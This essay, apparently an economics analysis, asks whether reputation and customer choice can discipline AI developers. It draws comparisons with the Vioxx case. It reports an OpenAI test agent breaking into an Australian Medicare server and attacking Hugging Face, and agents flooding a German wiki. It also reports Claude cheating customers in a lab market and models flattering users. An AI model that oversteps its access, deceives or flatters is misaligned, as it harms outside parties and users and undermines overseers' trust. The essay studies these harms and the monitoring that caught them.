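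Many insurers restricted Vioxx, largely because it cost many times as much as older painkillers, but their most valuable contribution was their records. Kaiser Permanente, a Californian organisation, both insures and treats its members, so its records showed which drugs they had taken and who had later been in hospital. Graham and colleagues used this data to study about 1.4 million members who had taken painkillers of this general type. They found 8,143 cases of serious heart disease and compared them with similar members who had stayed well. Patients on Vioxx were about 1.6 times as likely to have had serious heart disease as those on Pfizer's rival drug, Celebrex, and on high doses of Vioxx the risk was more than three times as great.

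No patient and very few doctors could make this kind of comparison. An insurer can make it only if it keeps members long enough to see the harm and has a reason to look. Once someone had established the danger, informed buyers mattered a good deal, because doctors would have stopped prescribing Vioxx at once even if Merck had tried to keep it on sale.

### What Vioxx cost Merck

On the day Merck withdrew Vioxx, the company's shares fell by about 27%, which reduced its value by some $27 billion. Part of this was the loss of the drug's future profits. If half of Vioxx's annual sales of $2.5 billion was profit after tax, and sales would have continued at that rate for another nine years, those profits were worth about $7 billion at a discount rate of 10%. The remaining $20 billion must mainly reflect the lawsuits that investors expected, stricter regulation and any loss of trust in Merck.

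In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle about 27,000 lawsuits over Vioxx. To qualify, claimants had to show that they had suffered a heart attack or a certain kind of stroke and had received at least 30 Vioxx pills. They could show this with pharmacy and hospital records. Merck later agreed to pay $950 million to settle government charges over its marketing of Vioxx, and $830 million to shareholders who accused it of misleading them about the drug's safety. The three settlements total about $6.6 billion, not counting lawyers' fees.

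There is much less evidence that doctors stopped trusting Merck's other products. Excluding Vioxx, Merck's sales were about $21.5 billion in 2004 and $22 billion in 2005. Sales might have grown faster without the scandal, but a serious loss of trust should have made them fall. By the end of 2007, Merck's shares were worth more than on the day before the withdrawal. Doctors seem to have judged Merck's drugs one at a time. The heart problems Vioxx caused were no reason to switch a patient whose asthma was under control on another Merck drug.

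These sums were small compared with the harm. The 2007 settlement comes to between $35,000 and $55,000 for each extra case of heart disease in Graham's estimate. It equaled only about two years of Vioxx sales, and Merck sold more than $11 billion of the drug in all. In their theory, David and colleagues assume that research and lawsuits cost too much for a company ever to profit by selling a dangerous drug until the danger comes out. Vioxx makes that assumption look doubtful. Merck may well have lost money on the drug after paying for research, promotion and lawyers, but any loss was not so large that every company in its position would expect one.

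Merck kept Vioxx on sale for four and a half years after it first learned of the extra heart attacks, and earned billions of dollars in that time. Merck may have believed its own explanation for the heart attacks, so this doesn't prove that it knew the drug was dangerous. But a company that earns this much while a drug's risk is uncertain has little reason to order a trial that would settle the question.

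### Trust, lawsuits and regulation

Economists have tried to measure the penalty beyond the Vioxx case by looking at share prices. They estimate how a company's shares would have moved without the bad news, given what the whole market did. If the shares would have risen by 1% but fall by 3% instead, the news cost shareholders 4%. For a company worth $10 billion, that is $400 million. If the recall itself costs $50 million, investors must expect $350 million in other damage.

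*The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985) applied this method to recalls of prescription drugs from 1974 to 1982 and of cars. Shareholders lost far more than the cost of destroying or repairing the faulty products. Rival companies' shares fell too. Economists often cite the paper as proof that markets punish unsafe products more severely than regulators do.

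Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) corrected errors in the earlier data on car recalls and found little sign that the recalls had hurt carmakers' shareholders. They did not re-examine the drug recalls. Even if the drug result is right, a fall in the share price reflects investors' expectations of lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers, and only the loss of customers is market discipline.

The losses of rival companies help to distinguish the effect of lost consumer trust from that of stricter regulation. A rival should gain when a competing drug disappears, since patients still need treatment. But it can lose if customers stop trusting the whole industry or if regulators become stricter with everyone. *The Economic Side Effects of Dangerous Drug Announcements* (Dranove and Olsen, 1994) examined drug sales and the FDA's behaviour, and found that stricter regulation explained the rivals'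 losses better than a fall in demand for their drugs. Investors had good reason to worry about regulation, because Congress had tightened drug laws after Elixir Sulfanilamide and thalidomide.

Pfizer's Celebrex, the main rival to Merck's Vioxx, seemed likely to take over many of Vioxx's patients. But in December 2004 a trial linked high doses of Celebrex to heart trouble as well, and Pfizer's shares fell by about 11% in a day. Investors seem to have been reacting to the news about Celebrex itself, not losing faith in drug companies generally.

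Customers can react much more strongly when they choose a product themselves. In 1982 somebody put cyanide into capsules of Tylenol, a painkiller sold without prescription, and killed seven people around Chicago. Johnson & Johnson, the maker, had done nothing to cause the poisoning, but Tylenol's market share fell from more than a third to less than a tenth within weeks. Mark Mitchell estimated in *The Impact of External Parties on Brand-Name Capital* (1989) that the damage to the brand cost shareholders more than a billion dollars. The company recalled 31 million bottles, introduced tamper-resistant packaging, and won back most of its customers within about a year.

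A brand name can be worth a great deal and lose that value very quickly. But the victims and cause of the Tylenol poisonings were obvious, and substitutes were easy to find. Customers punished a firm that was not to blame, which gives other firms a reason to prevent dramatic accidents but not necessarily to look for hidden ones.

Share prices also suggest that customers do little about harm to other people. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly studied 478 cases in which companies had broken environmental laws. The companies' shares lost about as much value as the companies paid in fines and other legal costs, so lost reputation explains almost none of the fall. Pollution mostly hurts people who live near a factory, and they are seldom its customers.

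## Whether harm from AI products can be noticed and traced

Some AI errors are much easier to trace than food poisoning. If a programmer runs a script written by a chatbot and gets an error message, she knows that the script failed and which product wrote it, and she can try a competitor's a minute later. The chance of discovery in the reputation formula is close to 100% for such errors, so even a developer that earns very little has a reason to fix them.

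A script partly written by AI can run without errors for a year before a thief finds a security hole in it, and by then the programmer may not remember which lines the AI wrote. Outside programming, too, people often can't tell that an AI product has harmed them. The harm may be spread so thinly across many people that no victim knows the cause, it may build up over weeks, or it may happen where only the developer can see it.

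### Five thousand cases that nobody can identify

Suppose that ten million people use a chatbot for a year, and that 5% of them would have become depressed anyway. If the chatbot raises the rate to 5.05%, it causes 5,000 extra cases of depression, but nobody can tell them apart from the other 500,000. A user who became depressed and blamed the chatbot would have about a 1% chance of being right. A doctor with 1,000 patients who use the chatbot would expect about 50 cases a year anyway, and one extra case every two years because of it.

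A trial would have to be enormous to detect this. If *p*<sub>1</sub> is the yearly rate without the product and *p*<sub>2</sub> the rate with it, the number of people needed in each group is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)².

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance test, which gives a false positive in one trial out of 20 when the product has no effect. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

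| Yearly rate with the product | Extra cases among ten million users | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5.05% | 5,000 | 3 million |
| 5.1% | 10,000 | 750,000 |
| 5.5% | 50,000 | 31,000 |
| 10% | 500,000 | 430 |

With three million people in each group, researchers should expect 150,000 cases without the chatbot and 151,500 with it. Chance typically moves the gap by about 535, so a gap of 1,500 is unlikely to be due to chance. With 31,000 in each group, the expected gap is only about 15, and chance typically moves it by 54. Detecting an effect one-tenth as large takes roughly a hundred times as many people.

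Researchers could skip the trial and compare users with people who don't use the chatbot, but then the two groups would have to be almost identical. Suppose that 10% of people have been depressed before, and that 14% of them become depressed in a given year, against 4% of everyone else, for an average of 5%. If 10.5% of the chatbot's users have been depressed before, their rate is 5.05% even if the chatbot has no effect. People who feel low may well talk to chatbots more than others do, so a difference of this size is plausible.

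Real trials of chatbots are far smaller. Reiter's *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* (large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots) describes a trial in which 100 patients used a Google system to prepare for a medical appointment while doctors watched. The doctors never had to stop a session, though in three cases they added safety information or corrected a minor error. This is reassuring only about frequent harm. If 3% of sessions were bad enough to stop, a trial of 100 patients would still have about a 5% chance of including none.

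Reiter found better evidence in Danish medical records. Olsen and colleagues searched psychiatrists' notes from September 2022 to June 2025 for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 cases in which a chatbot had done harm, for example by strengthening a patient's delusions or mania. These were fewer than 0.1% of the patients the psychiatric service treated. The count leaves out people who never saw a psychiatrist, as well as patients whose doctors didn't ask about chatbots or didn't write down the answer. It may also include some patients whose delusions would have grown anyway. Doctors could recognise these cases because the patients had talked to the chatbot about the delusion itself. If chatbots slightly increased ordinary depression, the notes would contain no such clue.

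### Harm that builds up over weeks

In the summer of 2025, newspapers reported many cases of people who had talked to chatbots for long periods and come to believe in conspiracies or in their own special destiny. Some were hospitalized, and a few killed themselves. ChatGPT had been publicly available for more than two years by then, but earlier reports had been rare. Users are unlikely to complain while this is happening, because they feel the chatbot understands them better than anyone else does.

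*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested how ChatGPT behaves in conversations about conspiracies, delusions and fringe science. Each conversation began with one of 14 opening messages, and another AI model played the user for 20 turns. Research assistants graded each reply for good behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and for bad behaviour, such as treating a delusion as true. In the ordinary ChatGPT app, the older model, GPT-4o, scored about three times as high for bad behaviour as its successor, GPT-5. GPT-4o suggested outside help most often at the fourth turn, so a tester who stopped there would have judged the model too favourably.

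The graders agreed with each other only moderately, and an AI played the troubled users and may not have behaved as real ones would. Still, the study shows how hard it is for outsiders to test a chatbot. Most researchers reach models through the API, a connection meant for other software, because it is cheap and easy to automate. GPT-4o scored nearly twice as high for bad behaviour through the API as in the public app. When Kirgis and colleagues retested one API connection two months later under the same name, its behaviour had reversed completely.

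Newer models are not always more cautious. In September 2026, Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots for *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. The simulated user mentioned suicidal thoughts and then refused every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. Every chatbot suggested help at first. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten. The study could compare two versions of a chatbot in five cases, and the newer version stopped suggesting help sooner in all five.

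The newer versions weren't necessarily worse, because nobody knows how persistent a chatbot ought to be, and the most persistent one rarely asked whether the user was safe once the conversation had moved on. But a customer who judged these products by their first reply would have thought them almost identical. The tests also used the API, and Kirgis and colleagues' results make it hard to be sure that the apps behave the same way.

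Evidence of slow harm also goes out of date quickly. The Danish notes end in June 2025. By the time Olsen and colleagues published in 2026, OpenAI had replaced ChatGPT's default model and then updated the replacement.

### What a drug has that a chatbot lacks

A chatbot's developer can change the model, or the hidden instructions that go with it, without telling anybody, so reports of harm from different months may concern different versions. The painkiller Vioxx, by contrast, was the same substance in 2004 as in 1999, so evidence from any of those years counted for or against the same product.

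A drug also has a known dose. Researchers found that patients on high doses of Vioxx had a higher risk than others, which made it more likely that the drug was to blame. It is much less clear how to measure a dose of chatbot use, because counting minutes or messages would treat someone who asks for forty recipes the same as someone who spends the same hour discussing whether the neighbours are spying on him.

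Prescriptions also make harm from drugs easier to trace than harm from chatbots. Kaiser Permanente could look up which of its members had taken Vioxx because doctors had prescribed it and pharmacies had recorded the sale. Nobody prescribes ChatGPT, so a hospital that treats a patient for mania will know that he takes lithium but will learn that he uses a chatbot only if someone thinks to ask.

Finally, doctors share a standard list of outcomes, so a computer can count reports of heart attacks from different countries and work out a proportional reporting ratio. AI failures can have so little in common that reports of them can't be combined into a rate. Sean McGregor, who founded a public database of AI incidents, gives three examples in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026): a camera that read the writing on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, a companion chatbot that allegedly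 influenced a teenager towards suicide, and criminals who used face-swapping software to get past a bank-style identity check.

Even experts reading the same conversation may disagree about whether the chatbot did something wrong. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge its models' replies to people in distress, any two of them agreed 71% to 77% of the time.

### What OpenAI could count

Clinicians worked on OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025. It estimated that in a given week 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Kirgis and colleagues cite Sam Altman's figure of 800 million weekly users that month, which would put about 1.2 million people in the first group and 560,000 in the second, with some people in both.

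OpenAI got these numbers by writing detailed descriptions of what each kind of distress looks like in a conversation, having outside clinicians review them, and searching real conversations for matches. Almost every conversation is about something else, so even a low rate of false matches can outnumber the real ones. Suppose 0.05% of users show signs of suicidal planning, and the search finds 90% of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand other users. It would flag about 0.145% of all users, and more than two-thirds of those would be mistakes. OpenAI warns of this problem and says that small changes in method can change the results a lot. The announcement doesn't give the search's error rates, so nobody outside the company can correct for them.

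The estimates also don't measure harm. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so many will be suicidal for unrelated reasons, and some of them may be better off for being able to talk to it. To learn how many users ChatGPT harmed, OpenAI would need to know what happened to these users afterwards and what would have happened without it.

OpenAI also reported that, on a set of hard conversations about mental health, the updated GPT-5 gave acceptable replies 92% of the time by the company's automatic scoring, compared with 27% for the version it replaced. OpenAI's technical notes explain that it built the test around cases its existing models handled badly, so 27% is a poor guide to ordinary use. Still, the difference between the two versions is very large, and users of the earlier one could not have known about it at the time. Outsiders can't check either figure, and Kirgis and colleagues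 complain that independent researchers have to take the few reports of this kind at face value.

### The Medicare portal

A developer may also be slow to notice what its own models have done. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

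OpenAI had given the agent a research question about medical spending as part of an internal test. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. It first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another government institute, then turned to the Medicare site and found a way to make the server run its commands without a password. It read parts of internal program files, got a list of files, and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records.

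The Australian government did not notice the break-in. OpenAI found it only because its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July led it to search billions of past test and training runs. Its security team had written up the Australian case by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, OpenAI emailed an inbox where the public can report security problems. Staff at the agency that runs Medicare opened the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after it arrived.

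OpenAI told ITPro that it had spent the time since August "validating and investigating the facts" (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*). That is a fair reason for some of the delay, since a company that reports every unconfirmed suspicion will send out many false alarms. It is a weaker reason for saying nothing for four weeks to the owner of a server with an open security hole. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later conceded the point to an Australian parliamentary inquiry, saying the company had learned that it is better to inform people even when it has only part of the story (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026).

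On 16 September, OpenAI published six reports of its models misbehaving but did not include the Medicare break-in. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* suggests that this followed from OpenAI's rules, which put cases that affect other organisations on a slower track. There can be good security reasons for the delay, because announcing a vulnerability before its owner has fixed it makes it easier for others to break in. But it also means that the public learns about cases with outside victims later than about other cases.

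Customers could not have applied any pressure before OpenAI reported the incident. The agent was not on sale, the victim had not bought anything, and for almost two months nobody seems to have known about it. Australia's deputy prime minister called the effects relatively minor, and OpenAI might have reported a more serious incident, such as a theft of patients' records, much sooner.

Outsiders can sometimes discover an AI agent's misbehavior without the developer's help if the agent leaves public traces. In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on an old German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's public edit history, a kind of record that most servers don't keep. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly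 disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

### Incidents that reach the news

The public depends mainly on journalists to learn about harms that aren't in developers' own records. McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018, hoping that companies and governments would contribute to it as airlines and their regulators share accident reports. Eight years later, he writes that this has mostly not happened. A company that writes an honest account of a harm may have to give it to a plaintiff's lawyers if it is sued. Many companies instead collect user complaints and bug reports and keep them private.

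Booth (2026), in TIME, describes the database as a crowd-sourced collection of media reports. It recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that additions rose from 108 between November and January to 148 between May and July 2026, when the numbering reached Incident 1618. Editors often add an incident long after it happened, so the totals for past years keep changing.

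The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a larger monitor that automatically gathers incidents from news articles. By early December 2026 it listed about 19,565 incidents and "hazards", roughly twelve times as many as the AI Incident Database. The two evidently count different things. One of the OECD's newest entries was a lawsuit in which a Dutch data company accused OpenAI of training ChatGPT on its product database without permission, which is a very different kind of harm from an injury that puts someone in hospital. A third source, MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), sorts the AI Incident Database's reports into categories, so it isn't an independent check on the numbers.

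These databases show what can go wrong, but they are very poor evidence of how often it does. The number of recorded incidents can rise because AI does more harm, because more people use it, or because editors decide that readers want such stories. The OECD notes that incidents have become a smaller share of all news about AI even while they seem to get more attention. In *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), it found that coverage of some themes had grown while others had received comparatively little. Reiter adds that most people have never heard of the databases and so won't report to them. Most drug reactions go unreported too, but a drug's maker must report the ones it hears about.

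Reported harm often can't be traced to a particular developer's model. In August 2025, scammers advertised a fake investment scheme with what looked like an AI-generated video of Guernsey's chief minister. The AI Incident Database lists the tools used as unknown. The 5,000 extra cases of depression in the earlier example would never appear in such a database, because no single case would be newsworthy.

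### More than a pharmacy knows

There is a good argument that AI harm should eventually be easier to trace than harm from drugs. A pharmacy's records show that a patient collected 30 pills, but not whether or when she took them. A chat log contains every word that the user and the chatbot exchanged, with the time, and the developer can record which version of the model was running. None of this depends on anyone remembering what happened or filling in a form. AI products don't have a fixed formula as drugs do, but that matters much less to someone who knows exactly when the product changed.

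Developers have already used such records in ways that no drug regulator could match. OpenAI found a roughly hour-long break-in among billions of runs, nearly two months after it happened. Anthropic's head of safeguards testified that the company reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts after the attack on Hugging Face and found no evidence that its own models had broken into Australian government sites, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*. After OpenAI began monitoring its training runs in real time, it was able to tell the state of New South Wales about another break-in within 48 hours.

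A large developer could run the trial that seemed impossible. ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users, more than a hundred times the number needed to fill both groups of the largest trial in the table. When OpenAI updates a model, it could keep a few million randomly chosen users on the old version for a while and compare them with users of the new one. Random selection would keep earlier depression from biasing the comparison. The trial would not show whether people would be better off using neither version, but it would show whether one was worse than the other, which is useful to a customer choosing a product.

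A chat log usually doesn't show what happened to the user afterward. Someone who stops writing may have recovered, switched to a competitor or died. For Vioxx, Kaiser Permanente had records of both the drug and the outcome. Doing the same for chatbots would require linking chat logs to medical records, and many people would reasonably object to a company or a government using their most private conversations that way. Some conversations leave no log at all, because people can run downloaded models on their own computers.

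The other obstacle is access to usage data. Reiter points out that developers treat this data as a commercial secret, so only a developer's own employees can look for harm spread thinly across many users, and the developer would suffer if they found it. A developer may still look, as OpenAI did in 2025, and can fix what it finds. If it fixes the fault quietly, its users are safer, but customers learn nothing that would help them choose between it and a more careless rival.

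## Whether users choose the safer AI product when they can tell

Even if developers published everything they knew about their models' faults, customers would still have to understand the information, prefer the safer model and act on that preference. Diners in Los Angeles did so once restaurants posted their hygiene grades, but a letter grade is easy to read and diners want to avoid food poisoning. AI users also avoid systems that give them wrong answers, though not very skilfully. However, some harmful AI behaviour is pleasant for the user.

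### Ten systems, some of them bad

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, tested how well people avoid bad AI systems depending on how much they know about them. They recruited 330 people online for three tasks: judging whether a patch of skin looked cancerous, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was fake. Each task had ten rounds, and in each one participants could answer themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten cents. After each round, participants learned whether the answer was right and got ten new systems, so nobody could find a good one and stick with it.

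The researchers simulated the systems. Good ones were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten were bad. Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw each system's score on an accuracy test. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the bad ones, much as a real model can do well on a benchmark and badly in ordinary use. The design determines how useful the scores could be, and participants' earnings show how much the scores helped in practice:

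| Bad systems in ten | Chance that a randomly chosen system is right | Chance if it has a high score | Extra correct answers per ten rounds when people saw scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 0.3 (possibly chance) |

Seeing the scores helped people pick better systems but didn't make them delegate more often. The scores almost made up for a doubling of the number of bad systems from three to six, which supports the view that institutions can help customers even with incomplete information. When nine in ten systems were bad, the scores helped little because three of the four high-scoring systems were also bad.

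Participants learned little from 30 rounds of feedback. Those who saw no scores overestimated the number of bad systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine. Across the groups with and without scores, people delegated about 60% of decisions when three systems were bad, 48% when six were and 33% when nine were. They adjusted in the right direction but not nearly enough, since they would have done better by tossing a coin when nine systems were bad.

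A final group of 30 people had full information, so they could always identify the good systems, even though nine in ten were bad. They still delegated only 57.7% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. Compared with delegating everything, this cost them an average of 147 coins, or about five correct answers out of 30, which means they got only about half of their own decisions right. Erlei and colleagues suggest that these people were overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI. The exact percentage is uncertain with so few participants, but a developer that proves its model is reliable may gain fewer customers than that reliability justifies.

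The experiment measures accuracy, not harm to others. A bad system cost the person who chose it ten cents and affected no one else. Erlei and colleagues deliberately left out safety and fairness, and they warn that users might underestimate such risks even with full information. The bad systems also did far worse than guessing on a question with two possible answers, whereas a real model's faults are usually much less obvious.

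### Experts who can cheat

A seller may also profit by misleading its customers. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) studied this problem in laboratory markets for a credence good. Each market had four experts and four customers, who met only once. A customer was equally likely to have a big problem or a small one, and only the expert could tell which. The expensive treatment cost the expert 6 and solved both kinds. The cheap one cost 2 and solved only small problems. A solved problem was worth 10 to the customer, and a customer who stayed out of the market received 1.6.

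In some markets people played the experts, and in others the experts were played by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was instructed to earn as much as possible for itself. The customers were always people. Erlei compared markets without rules to markets with one of two rules. Verifiability let experts charge only for the treatment they had given. Liability required them to solve the problem but still let them overcharge.

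| Rule | Customers who approached a human expert | Customers who approached an AI expert | Share of possible income earned with human experts | Share earned with AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 44–50% | 61% | 37–38% |
| Verifiability | 66% | At most 67% | 65% | 39–43% |
| Liability | 78% | 77–78% | 84% | 83–84% |

Customers were right to be wary of the AI. Without rules, it always gave the cheap treatment and charged for the expensive one. In these markets, four customers together earned at most 3.6 on average, less than the 6.4 they would have earned if they had all stayed away. With human experts, who cheated less, they earned 7.4.

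Liability removed the gap between human and AI experts, as one might expect from Dulleck and colleagues' earlier finding that liability keeps markets with human sellers from failing. Verifiability mostly did not help, and in one case it helped the AI mislead people. A version of Claude that had seen 300 choices by earlier human customers charged 4 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, which gave it a profit of 2 either way. Customers could reasonably infer that it had no reason to cheat, and they approached it as often as human experts, but it gave all of them the cheap treatment.

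Every market had four competing experts, so the experiment can't show how much difference competition made. Competition didn't make the AI honest, and it didn't always keep prices down. In theory, competition under liability should have pushed the price of the expensive treatment down to 5, but two of the three versions of Claude set it at 8, close to what a seller without rivals would charge. With those versions, liability got customers' problems solved, but the experts kept most of the gain.

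Customers did reward honesty when they could see it. In a further experiment, human experts could let an AI act for them and choose its goal. Many told it to maximise their and the customer's combined earnings instead of just their own. When customers could see these goals, those experts took business from experts who gave their AI selfish goals and from experts who didn't use AI, and the market did better than one with only human experts. When the goals were hidden, the advantage disappeared.

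This is good evidence for the market position, but the result depends on customers seeing the AI's true aim and on the AI pursuing it. Erlei could guarantee that customers saw the aim by showing them the AI's instructions. A real developer can publish its aims too, but its model may not follow them. For example, OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged flattery, yet in 2025 the company released an update that flattered users.

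### Advice that takes the user's side

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common it is and how people respond to it. The 11 models they tested, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The tests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong in all 2,000 cases, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

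The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past over eight turns with one of two chatbots. The first endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do, while the second disapproved of what they had done. People who spoke to the first rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those who spoke to the second, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Both effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants read a single reply about an imagined conflict.

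Participants also rated flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality across the experiments. In the live conversations and one of the other experiments, they were about 13% more inclined to return with similar questions when the replies were flattering, and they trusted the chatbot's ability and integrity 6% to 9% more. Some described a chatbot that had merely echoed them as "objective" or "fair". Participants trusted the same reply less when told it came from an AI rather than a human, but it influenced them just as much.

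Part of the harm falls on the friend or partner the user is in a dispute with, who has no say in which chatbot the user returns to. When participants wrote to the other person in their dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

The study doesn't quite show that people choose flattery when they can recognise it. Each participant used only one kind of chatbot, and no label told them whether it was flattering. The less flattering chatbot disapproved of their behaviour, and one that raised the same doubts more tactfully might have been more popular. A stated intention to return after one conversation is also weaker evidence than months of use. But most users choose a chatbot without any such label, so the ratings are still a fair guide to what a developer would learn by asking its customers. Cheng and colleagues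 conclude that market forces alone probably won't reduce sycophancy.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company consulted its customers and followed their feedback when it released a version of GPT-4o that flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Part of the cause was how OpenAI trained the model. During one stage of training, the model writes answers, several scoring systems rate them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to produce more answers like those that score well. For the April update, OpenAI added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new score probably made the model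 more likely to agree with them.

The update then did well on OpenAI's automatic tests, including most tests of behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of people on the old version. These users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests required before release measured it. The testers' impressions were the only evidence against the update, and the company released it because users had liked it.

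Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* reports that the objectors included the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, and that managers overruled the objectors when the A/B test showed that users kept coming back. The article summarises a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

OpenAI began the release on 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the 27th, the company had concluded from early usage, internal signals and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. In its first public explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later promised to test for sycophancy and to hold back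 a model with behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good.

User feedback therefore helped both to cause the problem and to end it. This was possible because a thumbs-up records how one person felt about one answer, while people who discuss an update with each other can compare many answers. People may also recognise flattery more easily when it is aimed at somebody else.

The quick withdrawal was a limited success for market feedback, because the update was so extreme that people noticed within days. The previous version also had problems. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that in March, before the update, Sam Altman and other company leaders were receiving puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had. Customers who feel that way are unlikely to cancel their subscriptions.

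### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. GPT-4o behaved worse than GPT-5 in the tests by Kirgis and colleagues, although GPT-5 still flattered users and rarely pushed back. OpenAI listed less "emotional reliance" among the improvements. Many users objected, and the company soon brought GPT-4o back. It retired the model from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

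Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts on X that used the campaign's hashtag, #keep4o, between August 2025 and March 2026. They came from 6,270 accounts and were in 38 languages. About 22,900 posts gave a reason for keeping the model or opposing the changes, and many gave two:

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
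| Style and quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No adequate replacement | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical values | 25% |
| Personal support and shared history | 11% |

These people praised GPT-4o for sounding natural and understanding context rather than for flattering them, and some had built their work around it. But the warmth they missed is hard to separate from the behaviour that worried researchers. In 21% of the roughly 27,600 posts that made a specific demand, users wanted OpenAI to stop or reverse changes to how its models behaved, including safety measures. One such measure, which OpenAI confirmed in September 2025, switched sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model, regardless of which one the user had chosen.

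The posts can't show how many customers agreed, because the accounts in the sample amount to fewer than one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users, and people who welcomed the change had little reason to use the hashtag. Wu also used GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model in dispute, to sort the posts, and has so far checked only part of its sorting against a human reader's.

OpenAI's actions are more informative than the number of posts. A fairly small group of devoted users persuaded the company to restore a model for six months, even though it tested worse than its replacement. OpenAI then retired the model despite even more posts than in August, which suggests that a developer can override such customers when it wants to. The wider backlash also faded. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) studied 668,000 Reddit posts about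 AI products and found that opinion of OpenAI's models recovered with the release of GPT-5.1.

### Invented facts, refusals and flattery

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed 388 users of AI assistants in late 2025 about what they liked and disliked. They recruited mainly through Reddit groups and professional networks, so most respondents were heavy users, and many worked in technology. Respondents rated the importance of nine possible reasons for using each assistant. ChatGPT's users gave the highest rating to its interface, Claude's to how well it suited their work, and DeepSeek's to recommendations from other people.

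Safety wasn't one of the nine reasons people rated, so the ratings can't show how much they valued it. The closest reason was whether a product's content policy suited them. This was the top reason among Grok users, though only 26 of them answered. Grok seems to attract people who find other assistants too restrictive.

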